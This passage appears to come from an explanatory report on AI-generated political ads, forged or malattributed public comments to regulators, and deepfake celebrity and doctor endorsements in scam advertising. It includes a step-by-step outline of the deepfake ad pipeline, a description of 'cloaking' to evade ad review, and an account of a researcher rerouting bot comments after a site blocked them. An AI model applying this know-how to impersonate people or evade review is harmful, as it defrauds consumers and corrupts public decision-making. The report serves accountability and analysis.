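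Even $187 million for AI-made ads is only about 2% to 3% of spending on American political advertising for the cycle. In late October, Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total above $7 billion, and Dale Leal reports an estimate above $10 billion from the tracking firm AdImpact.

Many of the 220 ads did not imitate a real person. Campaigns also use AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of two people shaking hands. According to Raw Story, nearly half of the ads showed AI versions of real politicians, which would be roughly 100. That is the closest available figure for this report's subject, but it leaves out imitations of people who aren't politicians and may include candidates who approved a synthetic version of themselves. It also doesn't separate ads that attribute made-up statements to someone from ads that only show the person in a silly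 scene.

These percentages depend on how the project finds ads. Its staff follow news reports, search for ads with AI labels and look for signs of AI in the advertising they already monitor. Journalists are much more likely to write about an ad that fakes a senator than one that fakes a handshake, so the true share of AI-made ads that copy politicians is probably below half. Searching for labels favours labelled ads, so the true share with labels is probably below 27%. Raw Story reports that many ads were discovered only because they ran in one of the 30 states that require some disclosure.

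An unlabelled ad can be hard to identify as AI-generated. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined one that showed the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt in a polling place, using detection software that can make mistakes and clues such as blurred signs and an oddly folded flag. A more carefully made ad could easily be left out of the count. The count also covers only broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital advertising, so it would not include a robocall like Kramer's.

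Unlabelled ads tended to have more money behind them. In the September count, they made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, or about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one. Ridout and Franz, who help direct the Wesleyan project, connect the missing labels with the patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

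The gap between the parties is too wide to come simply from Republicans buying more advertising. Over two weeks in late October, Republicans and their allies paid for about two-thirds of the advertising in the Texas Senate race, but 93% of the spending in Georgia was on the Democratic side. Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads, partly because Trump and other party leaders have promoted the AI industry. He told the *Times* that Democratic candidates take a bigger risk because they would be using a tool they say the government should regulate. Cost probably matters too. Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, though that advantage is open to both parties.

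Greenwood reports a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. In the same poll, 84% also objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate, even though that candidate could have agreed to it.

Talarico tried to use this dislike with an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI." Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. He won his race in a year when Republicans lost heavily. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads.

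## How do officials receive letters from people who never wrote them?

A forged letter reaches an official the same way a real one does, through a web form or an inbox that accepts whatever name the sender types. The person named may never see it, whereas someone imitated in a campaign ad will probably hear about it because the ad goes to voters. American federal agencies generally have to invite written comments before they make a rule, and many state and local bodies do the same. Administrative lawyers call comments submitted under other people's names "malattributed", the term used in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022).

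### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021). Almost all of them came from three sources:

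- A campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group, produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, at a cost of $4.2 million. Officials in Congress got another half a million fake letters.
- A 19-year-old student in California sent 7.7 million comments against repeal, using automated software and fake names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).
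- Another 1.6 million comments against repeal came from someone the investigators could not identify.

The industry campaign is the clear case of false attribution to real people. It hired lead generators, companies that collect contact details for marketers. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and falsely reported that the people had agreed to join the campaign. One used records stolen in a data breach and posted online. The student apparently invented the names, so those comments misled the commission without using real people's identities.

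According to internal documents, the industry aimed to provide "volume and intellectual cover" for the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai. The commission voted 3–2 for repeal that December. It would probably have done so anyway, since Pai had proposed the repeal.

None of this required a language model. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* explains how one campaign varied its text by swapping synonyms. A sentence with eight slots and three choices for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. A person reading a few of them might not notice the pattern, but software can find it. Analysts who searched for such patterns judged that only about 800,000 of the comments were both unique and authentic. The attorney general's figures leave roughly four million that were not fake, and form letters with willing signers probably explain much of the difference.

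### Two experiments with machine-written text

In October 2019 Max Weiss tested whether a language model could produce comments without a recognisable pattern. Idaho had asked the federal government to let it change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, and a federal website was taking comments. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments from 21 earlier consultations about similar proposals. The model generated about 179,000 comments. Weiss read 2,082, kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them at random intervals over four days. After 897 comments the site stopped responding to Weiss's laptop, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

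The machine-written comments made up 55% of the 1,810 that the agency received. Weiss identified them to the agency and withdrew them. In a survey, 108 people who had passed a screening test correctly distinguished them from the other comments 49.63% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Weiss had discarded about half of the machine-written comments he reviewed, so the result applies to the model's better output. This matters much less now because current models rarely write anything incoherent.

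The experiment did not falsely attribute any comments to real people, because the program filled in only a text box. Some comments did include made-up biographical details, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho. On a form with a name field, a forger could have submitted such a comment under a real resident's name.

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment on elected officials by Sarah Kreps and her Cornell colleague Douglas Kriner. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then gave these to GPT-3 as samples and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They treated a reply as a sign that the office believed a real constituent had written the email.

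Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. With around 16,000 emails in each group, that gap is very unlikely to be chance, so some offices did respond to a difference and the headline slightly overstates the result. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, but up to four points lower for machine-written letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few of the machine-written letters contained careless mistakes. At least one legislator noticed a letter that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter."

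A reply is an imperfect measure, since an office may answer politely without believing or counting the letter. The senders, including Rebecca Johnson, were also fictional, so checking whether they lived in the district could expose them but would miss a forger who used a real resident's name and address.

The crude text of the 2017 campaigns helped investigators later, but it did not protect the decision, because the attorney general's findings came out in May 2021, more than three years after the repeal. Kreps and Kriner are therefore too generous to the government when they write that it foiled the campaigns only because the technology was so crude.

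Febrizio (2023) argued that ChatGPT seemed unlikely to bring new problems to federal rulemaking because of existing safeguards. This argument is strongest where officials have to weigh reasons, as federal agencies do. An agency must consider the relevant points that commenters raise, but it isn't holding a vote, so ten thousand letters making the same point should carry about as much legal weight as one. The argument is weaker for local boards, whose members may be elected and may care a great deal about how many residents are angry. Most of the recent cases involve state and local bodies.

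### Southern California's gas heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and it rejected the rules 7–5.

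Public records later showed that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

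CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, explained the volume by saying that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. Klink said the campaign educated residents about the rules' cost and made it easy for them to write to the board.

The district's staff had doubts about the letters. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address, but this does not prove they were fake, because a platform may send letters from its own address for people who agreed to them. The staff therefore wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about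 one.

Suppose the five were a random sample of all the senders. Three denials out of five is 60%, but a wide range of true rates could easily produce that result:

- If about 15% of the letters were false, a random five would include three or more denials 2.5% of the time.
- If about 95% were false, a random five would include three or fewer denials 2.5% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%, which means between about 3,000 and 19,000 of 20,000 letters.

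Even that range is too precise, because the five people who answered were not a random sample. Someone who learns of a forged letter may be angry enough to reply, a genuine sender may be glad to confirm, and many people will take an unexpected email from a government office for a scam. The share of false letters could be anywhere from under 2% (3 of 172), if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 99% (170 of 172), if none of them had. Getting more answers would narrow the interval without removing this bias. For a margin of ten percentage points either way, the district would need about 96 answers, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people at the same reply rate.

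The district called its check inconclusive. It is reasonable to believe the three people who denied writing, though any of them might have tapped a button in a message and forgotten it. There is not enough evidence to say whether most of the 20,000 letters were forged or real.

It is also unclear whether AI was used, or how. Clevinger told the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined the emails' language and metadata but did not definitely conclude that AI wrote them. The Sierra Club's press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate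 AI astroturf campaign* nevertheless refers to more than 20,000 "AI-generated comments". Whether or not AI was used, letters were sent in the names of three people who knew nothing about them.

It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the outcome. Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and the rules would have passed if two members had changed sides. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but that claim appeared in a sponsored trade article. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a US attorney had threatened a court challenge to any penalties on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances.

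### Other campaigns

In the San Francisco Bay Area, members of another air district's board received emails calling for more study of the economic effects of its rules. The emails came through Speak4, a platform that also advertises its use of AI. The client was the Common Sense Coalition, organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* reports that a watchdog obtained 85 of the emails and that the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed at least 10 used people's names without their consent. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

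Ten confirmed cases out of 85 is much stronger evidence than three out of more than 20,000. The ten cases set a minimum of about 12% for the emails obtained. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) treats all 85 as letters that residents did not write and send. Residents may not have composed any of them, but some residents may have agreed to the letters sent in their names.

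Green also reports that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The *Chronicle* had already exposed the letters by then, so the payment is weak evidence of who funded them. That spring, the district's staff noted local opposition and recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline. The constituents named on the emails answered that they had sent nothing and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving seemingly fake messages against renewable energy.

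The most detailed record comes from New Mexico, where developers want to build Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. KSFR's *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026) describes how canvassers for the project approached residents in at least three cities, and letters supporting its air quality permit then appeared on the state's website under some of those residents' names. Several elected officials said someone had misused their names too. In July 2026 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened an investigation of the developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure (Lopez, *New Mexico DOJ investigates alleged fake public comments on Project Jupiter*, 2026).

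Torrez's office analysed all 17,419 comments on the permit. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments*, gives the results:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments were copies of one form letter supporting the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each, and most listed phone numbers from outside the state.
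- About 4,700 comments, mostly opposing the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses, an average of more than 270 each.
- Another 22 carried the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and all came from one computer. Several of the officials told Torrez that they had neither written nor authorised them.

The 22 filings are the clearest sign of impersonation. The form letters are ambiguous, because the project's website offered visitors a ready-made letter and most of the addresses sent only one copy. The phone numbers are odd, but people often keep a number when they move. An internet address identifies only a connection, so the 4,700 comments could have come from a few people inventing opponents or from an organisation that collected letters from willing signers and uploaded them from its office.

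Torrez wrote that the letter "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment", but he concluded that a substantial share of the comments did not come from members of the public acting on their own. That could mean an organised campaign with willing signers, or it could mean forgery. Nothing Torrez has published shows that AI wrote any of the comments, and someone could produce thousands of copies of one letter without it.

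By contrast, a campaign in Knoxville, Tennessee, openly offered AI help but is not known to have misused anyone's name. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) describes how a new nonprofit texted residents about licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock and offered to draft emails to officials with AI. One resident, Ashley Smith, noticed that it would supply text only if she said she supported the cameras, and she wrote her own email against them. Craig Aaron, who helps lead Free Press, an advocacy group critical of Flock, calls the campaign astroturfing because he sees no real grassroots support behind it, but residents did decide for themselves whether to send the emails.

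### Which laws apply

Impersonation laws generally depend on what the sender knew and intended, not on whether AI wrote the text. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. A defendant could argue that a false name was not material because the agency is supposed to weigh the argument, not the signature. The statute would not normally cover letters to a local air board.

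Section 528.5 of California's penal code is a closer fit. It covers anyone who credibly impersonates a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Clewis's letter looks like credible impersonation, but a prosecutor would have to prove one of those purposes, and a consultant might answer that the only aim was to influence a vote. The state's identity theft law raises a similar question because it covers using another person's details for an unlawful purpose. Government Technology also mentions California's 2019 Bot Act, which requires some automated accounts to disclose that they are bots. That law covers attempts to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, so it probably doesn't cover emails about an air board's rule.

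The other obstacle is proving that a campaign's sponsors knew about the fraud. An industry group can hire a consultant, who hires a software firm, which buys names from someone else, and each can say that it trusted the next. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" in the 2017 campaign, so it concluded that they had not broken New York law, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

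Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million to settle cases over more than 5.3 million fake comments, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 83 cents per comment, compared with the roughly 50 cents the industry's campaign had spent on each. The penalty would deter a company that expected to be caught, but Fluent and React2Media had used the same methods on other agencies and officials.

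The newer cases have produced fewer results so far. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation of the Southern California letters had begun. Twenty-two California officials have asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both air district campaigns. In New Mexico, Torrez's inquiry was still under way in October, and he said it would consider possible criminal violations.

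As introduced in February 2026, California's SB 1159 would make clear that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings and public records, which would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. The bill would help against AI agents that comment on their own behalf, but it would do little for Clewis, because a forged letter claims to come from a human being and the agency would first have to discover that it didn't. Officials would also need to avoid discarding letters that residents wrote with a chatbot's help.

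### Checking who sent a letter

An agency can fairly easily check that a letter's sender is human, but preventing false attribution requires checking that the sender is the person named on the letter, which is harder. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. They might have stopped Weiss's program, but they would not stop a paid worker from typing in other people's names. One planning expert suggests in Planning Magazine that agencies ask for a ZIP code. This is easy for residents to provide, but it would do little to stop a forger with a marketing list that includes ZIP codes.

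A confirmation link is a stronger check, because the letter counts only if someone opens an email and clicks the link. A forger can get around it by supplying their own email address. The agency could prevent this by checking names against an official register and writing to the address listed there, but that is slow and requires the agency to hold more personal data.

Each extra step also loses some genuine commenters. If the South Coast district had counted only people who confirmed their letters when it wrote to them, it would have kept 2 of the 172. Far more real senders would confirm through a link sent at submission, but some would still miss it. Kelly Hickler, a planner who studies online participation, told Planning Magazine that commenting online lets people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities take part, and that fear of data leaks can put commenters off.

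Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who decides appeals over refused requests for information, made a similar trade-off in April 2026 by replacing email appeals with a web form. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the problem was long, error-filled appeals written with AI, not false names. Staff expected the form to make appeals shorter and easier to read, but they worried about people who were not "tech savvy", and one pointed out that anyone could paste AI text into it. Each appeal already cost €50. A similar fee on public comments would make ten thousand forged ones very expensive, but it would also keep many residents from commenting.

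The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification. New Mexico's environment department changed its portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Neither step would repair a record that already contains suspect letters. To deal with those letters, Torrez asked the department to set the flagged comments aside, mark them as unverified and seek a ruling on whether they count as evidence of public interest. He also advised it to consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them. Setting them aside temporarily is fair, but permanently rejecting all 10,000 form letters would discard the comments of every real supporter who used the project's website.

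The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends that agencies verify where possible that a human is submitting each comment, with attention to accessibility and privacy, and hold more hearings in person. Speakers at in-person hearings are hard to fake, but they may not represent the public well. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites research on 115 California cities in which the people who spoke at hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than their neighbours. Relying on hearings would therefore give officials more authentic comments, but from a less representative group.

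Officials who mainly want to know how many people support a proposal can avoid much of this problem by surveying a sample of residents. The Brennan Center recommends surveys of known constituents, and Kreps and Kriner suggest district polling. Because officials choose whom to ask, a forger gains nothing by sending in thousands of names. But surveys cost money and are a poor way to learn about things officials hadn't thought to ask, which is a large part of what written comments are for.

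## How are copied celebrities, doctors and experts used to sell things?

Someone who forges letters to an air board needs only names, because officials tend to count letters. Someone selling a menopause supplement needs a person whom customers will trust, so sellers copy film stars, politicians and doctors. The steps are much the same each time:

1. The maker takes clear footage of a real person speaking, often from a conference or a podcast.
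2. The maker clones the person's voice, generates a sales pitch in it and alters the mouth to match.
3. The maker posts the video from an ordinary account, or pays a social media company to show it as an advertisement.
4. Viewers who click the link reach a shop, a page asking for payment details or an invitation to an investment group.
5. They buy a product, which may earn the maker a commission, or they lose their money to a fraud.

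A paid advertisement also has to get past the platform's checks. One way is *cloaking*, which Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described when it sued several scam advertisers. The linked web page shows something harmless to Meta's review system and something different to real users.

### Doctors who never recommended anything

David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool, works on children's health and inequality. In August 2025 a colleague emailed to ask if he knew he was on TikTok. According to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, someone had altered footage of him speaking at a Public Health England conference. In the altered video he appeared to talk about "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which women who get too hot at night stick a leg out of bed. He then appeared to recommend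 a probiotic from a US company called Wellness Nest and mention a link in the account's profile.

Taylor-Robinson is not a menopause expert. The same account posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, which seem to use footage of a talk at the same conference. The maker probably chose both men because footage of them was convenient. Selbie doesn't use social media and learned of the videos from Full Fact. He called the one he saw "an amazing imitation" and its content "total nonsense".

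Taylor-Robinson's university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that they broke no rules. After he and his children reported them too, TikTok decided that the videos did break its rules but only limited their reach. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's email. The thermometer leg video had over 365,000 views by then. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

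Four American academics, including the Stanford pain specialist Sean Mackey, also told Full Fact that TikTok videos of them were fake. Full Fact found many more videos on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube that looked like deepfakes, including some of the late television doctor Michael Mosley. Mackey warned that such videos might lead patients to abandon proven treatments. His fear is reasonable, but Full Fact did not look for patients who had, or check the videos' health claims.

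It is unclear who made the videos. Wellness Nest pays *affiliates*, people who earn money by sending it customers, and some of the links had code of the kind sellers use to track these referrals. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. But in July it had responded to similar reports by writing that some affiliates' promotions went too far and that it could not monitor affiliates around the world. It did not answer when Full Fact asked whether the links belonged to its affiliate programme or had produced any sales. Like the lead generators in the net neutrality campaign, affiliates let a company benefit from a false attribution without making it or necessarily knowing about it.

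Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to use deepfakes to earn money from Wellness Nest, including whom to impersonate and how to avoid detection. Meta says one of the Brazilian groups it sued used deepfakes of a prominent physician to advertise unapproved health products and sold courses in the same tactics.

### Politicians and stars in paid advertisements

In one month, the research firm Fenimore Harper found more than 250 advertisements on Meta's platforms that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time, to promote an investment scam. The advertisers had spent over £21,000, or roughly £84 per advertisement, according to the consumer organisation Which?.

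Other well-known people appear in advertisements for fake cures. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* mentions Elon Musk and Fox News presenters "recommending" fake remedies for diabetes. In November 2026, the American investor Mark Cuban accused Facebook of running deepfake advertisements that used him in the same way. In *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams*, da Costa connects these advertisements with the $7.7 billion that the FBI says people over 60 lost in 2025. That figure covers fraud of every kind, so it is a poor measure of losses from fake endorsements.

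### How much do people lose?

Most of the other loss figures have a similar problem. The 2025 figure below comes from Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). The others come from *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), a lawyer's evidence to a US Senate committee.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $2.1 billion in 2025 | Losses Americans reported to the FTC from scams that began on social media, with or without AI |
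| $5.7 billion in 2024 | Losses they reported to the FTC from investment scams of all kinds |
| Over $200 million in the first quarter of 2025 | Losses from fraud using deepfakes, as estimated by Resemble AI, a deepfake detection company |
| $40 billion by 2027 | Deloitte's forecast of US fraud losses that generative AI could enable |

The FTC figures leave out people who never reported a loss, and they don't separate scams that used deepfakes from those that didn't. Resemble AI's estimate is more relevant because it covers deepfake fraud specifically, but that category also includes calls that use a clone of a relative's voice to ask for bail money. The company also benefits if the problem looks large.

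Deloitte's forecast is the least useful. It starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, more than the roughly $10 billion in fraud of all kinds that Americans reported to the FTC that year. That starting figure can hardly be AI fraud alone, so the $40 billion forecast probably isn't either.

Counts of advertisements give a better idea of how common false endorsements are. Ferraro cites Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which found that scam advertisements featuring famous people, often altered with AI, made up the "vast majority" of the reports it sent to platforms in 2024. But people may be more likely to notice and report a fake prime minister than a fake professor.

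### What Meta earns from scam advertising

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Reuters revealed this in November 2025, in the first of several articles based on internal documents. The articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A narrower estimate is that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a brand.

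Staff also estimated that Meta's users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. That is about $1.30 per thousand showings. At that rate, a fraudster who takes $1,000 from one person can pay for more than 750,000 showings, so a fake can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it.

Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged other suspects more in the auctions that decide which advertisements people see. A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, but if the software's estimates were accurate, Meta kept nine frauds for every honest business among advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds, and charged them all extra. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and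 that in tests scam reports fell and revenue declined slightly.

According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. That is about 4% of the $3.5 billion. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Stone also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. That may well be true, but he declined to give a better number, and only Meta has the data to produce one. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. A fall in reports is weak evidence of fewer scams, since people may have given up on reporting them. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company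 ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

Checking every advertiser's identity would make it harder for a banned fraudster to return under another name. Meta's staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. The company decided to check all advertisers only where the law required it. Taiwan required it and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement.

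Taiwan's digital ministry says that scam advertisements impersonating people or organisations then fell by 94%. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification reduced scam advertisements by at most 29%. The ministry had also introduced its own AI scanning and a website for public reports, so Meta's figure is probably a better guide to what verification achieves by itself. Meta also found that its system showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead.

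In May 2026 Santa Clara County sued Meta on behalf of the people of California. BLB&G (2026), a law firm working on the county's case, alleges that Meta deliberately weakened its safeguards, not just that it did too little.

### Matching celebrities' faces

Meta announced a more targeted measure in *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024), a facial recognition programme that enrols public figures and lets them leave at any time. When Meta suspects that an advertisement misuses a celebrity's image, it turns the face in the advertisement into numbers and compares them with numbers from the celebrity's photos, according to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. By February 2026 the programme covered more than 500,000 people.

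Meta said that facial recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements it caught in testing, and that user reports of them had fallen by 22%, according to Social Media Today. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many advertisements Meta still misses. A matching face doesn't prove fraud, because celebrities appear in many genuine advertisements. The programme would not help someone like Taylor-Robinson unless Meta enrolled him, and half a million people is a small fraction of those who have appeared in a clear video online.

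The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did too little to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), released on 3 December. It says Meta failed to properly assess tactics such as using AI to make public figures appear to have profited from an investment, and it suggests verifying advertisers. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still respond before the Commission decides.

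If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $10 billion based on 2024 revenue. Verifying every advertiser would also cost about $10 billion in the first year, including lost revenue, by Meta staff's highest estimate. Staff had expected fines of no more than $1 billion, so a penalty near the maximum would give Meta a much stronger financial reason to verify advertisers.

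### Actors who licensed their faces

Some people copied in advertisements and propaganda had signed contracts with avatar companies. These companies film an actor for about half a day, and their customers then write the avatar's scripts. AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025) reports that actors earn up to a few thousand euros.

Connor Yeates, a British actor, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed a three-year contract with the London company Synthesia for €4,600. He later discovered that his avatar had promoted Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup* (2023) describes similar videos supporting the junta. Futurism reports that Mark Torres, another Synthesia model, worried that "people will think I am involved in the coup."

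Venezuelan state television also broadcast Synthesia avatars, according to Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023). An avatar of the actor Dan Dewhirst played down the country's economic troubles in an American accent, according to International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm*. Dewhirst told the *Guardian* that he might have lost clients because of it.

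Viewers in Burkina Faso or Venezuela had probably never heard of these actors, so for them the avatars worked like invented personas. But the actors' friends and clients could recognise them and might think they had chosen the job. Unlike actors in ordinary commercials, who can read a script and turn it down, actors who license an avatar usually can't refuse a script unless the contract forbids that use.

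Those exclusions can be narrow. Adam Coy, a New York actor, sold a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. His contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so it permitted videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. The South Korean actor Simon Lee found videos that presented him as a surgeon or gynaecologist and promoted dubious remedies, including lemon balm tea for weight loss. His contract prevented him from having them removed. Listing permitted uses, such as staff training, would protect actors better than listing forbidden ones, because nobody can predict every objectionable script.

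Synthesia's business relies on getting people's consent and checking videos as customers make them, according to Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*. Alexandru Voica, its head of corporate affairs, told AFP that the propaganda got through partly because of a gap in how the company handled accurate but polarising content. Synthesia says it has since introduced new procedures. But an AFP journalist got an avatar on another platform to say outrageous things, so customers Synthesia turns away may be able to go elsewhere.

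### Copying people for a cause

By 2025, pro-Traoré videos were using the faces of much more famous people, with no sign that these were licensed. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Propaganda for Burkina Faso Junta Leader* (2025) lists fakes of Beyoncé, R. Kelly and the Pope. New Lines Magazine describes one video in which a fake Kelly sits at a piano and sings a prayer for Traoré.

People also copy celebrities to promote causes that most of the audience supports. In February 2025 the rapper Kanye West posted antisemitic messages and advertised a website selling a swastika T-shirt. Ori Bejerano and Guy Bar, who run an AI marketing business in Israel, responded with a video of AI copies of Jewish celebrities, including Scarlett Johansson, Adam Sandler, Steven Spielberg and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They wore T-shirts that showed a raised middle finger, a Star of David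 and the word "Kanye", and the video ended with a call to join the fight against antisemitism.

Bejerano and Bar had not asked any of them. According to *AI deepfake targets Kanye West after Nazi comments, swastika T-shirt* (Driver, 2025), both men's posts said the video was made with AI, but other people shared it as real.

Johansson said she had no tolerance for antisemitism, but she still objected to the video. "We must call out the misuse of AI, no matter its messaging," she wrote in a statement published in TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson Slams AI-Created Video of Celebrities Denouncing Kanye West*. She also urged the US government to pass laws limiting AI.

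Bar told The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, that he and Bejerano were making no profit, that the cause was very important, and that using only Jewish people made it "softer". The lack of profit may matter legally, since the right of publicity mainly covers commercial use. But a viral video is good publicity for an AI marketing business. His other points are weaker, because people who agree with a cause may still not want to lend their names to it, let alone to an obscene gesture. If Johansson had said nothing, she would have seemed to have taken part, and to object to the video she first had to assure people that she opposed antisemitism.

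## What happens when it enters a union vote?

Scarlett Johansson agreed with the cause that her AI copy promoted, but a deepfake in late 2023 showed Duncan Crabtree-Ireland attacking a contract he had just negotiated. He is the chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, an American union with more than 160,000 members, including actors, broadcasters and recording artists. Members were voting on whether to ratify the contract, which had ended a strike of nearly four months and included the first comprehensive terms on the use of AI in film and television.

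### The negotiator who seemed to oppose his own deal

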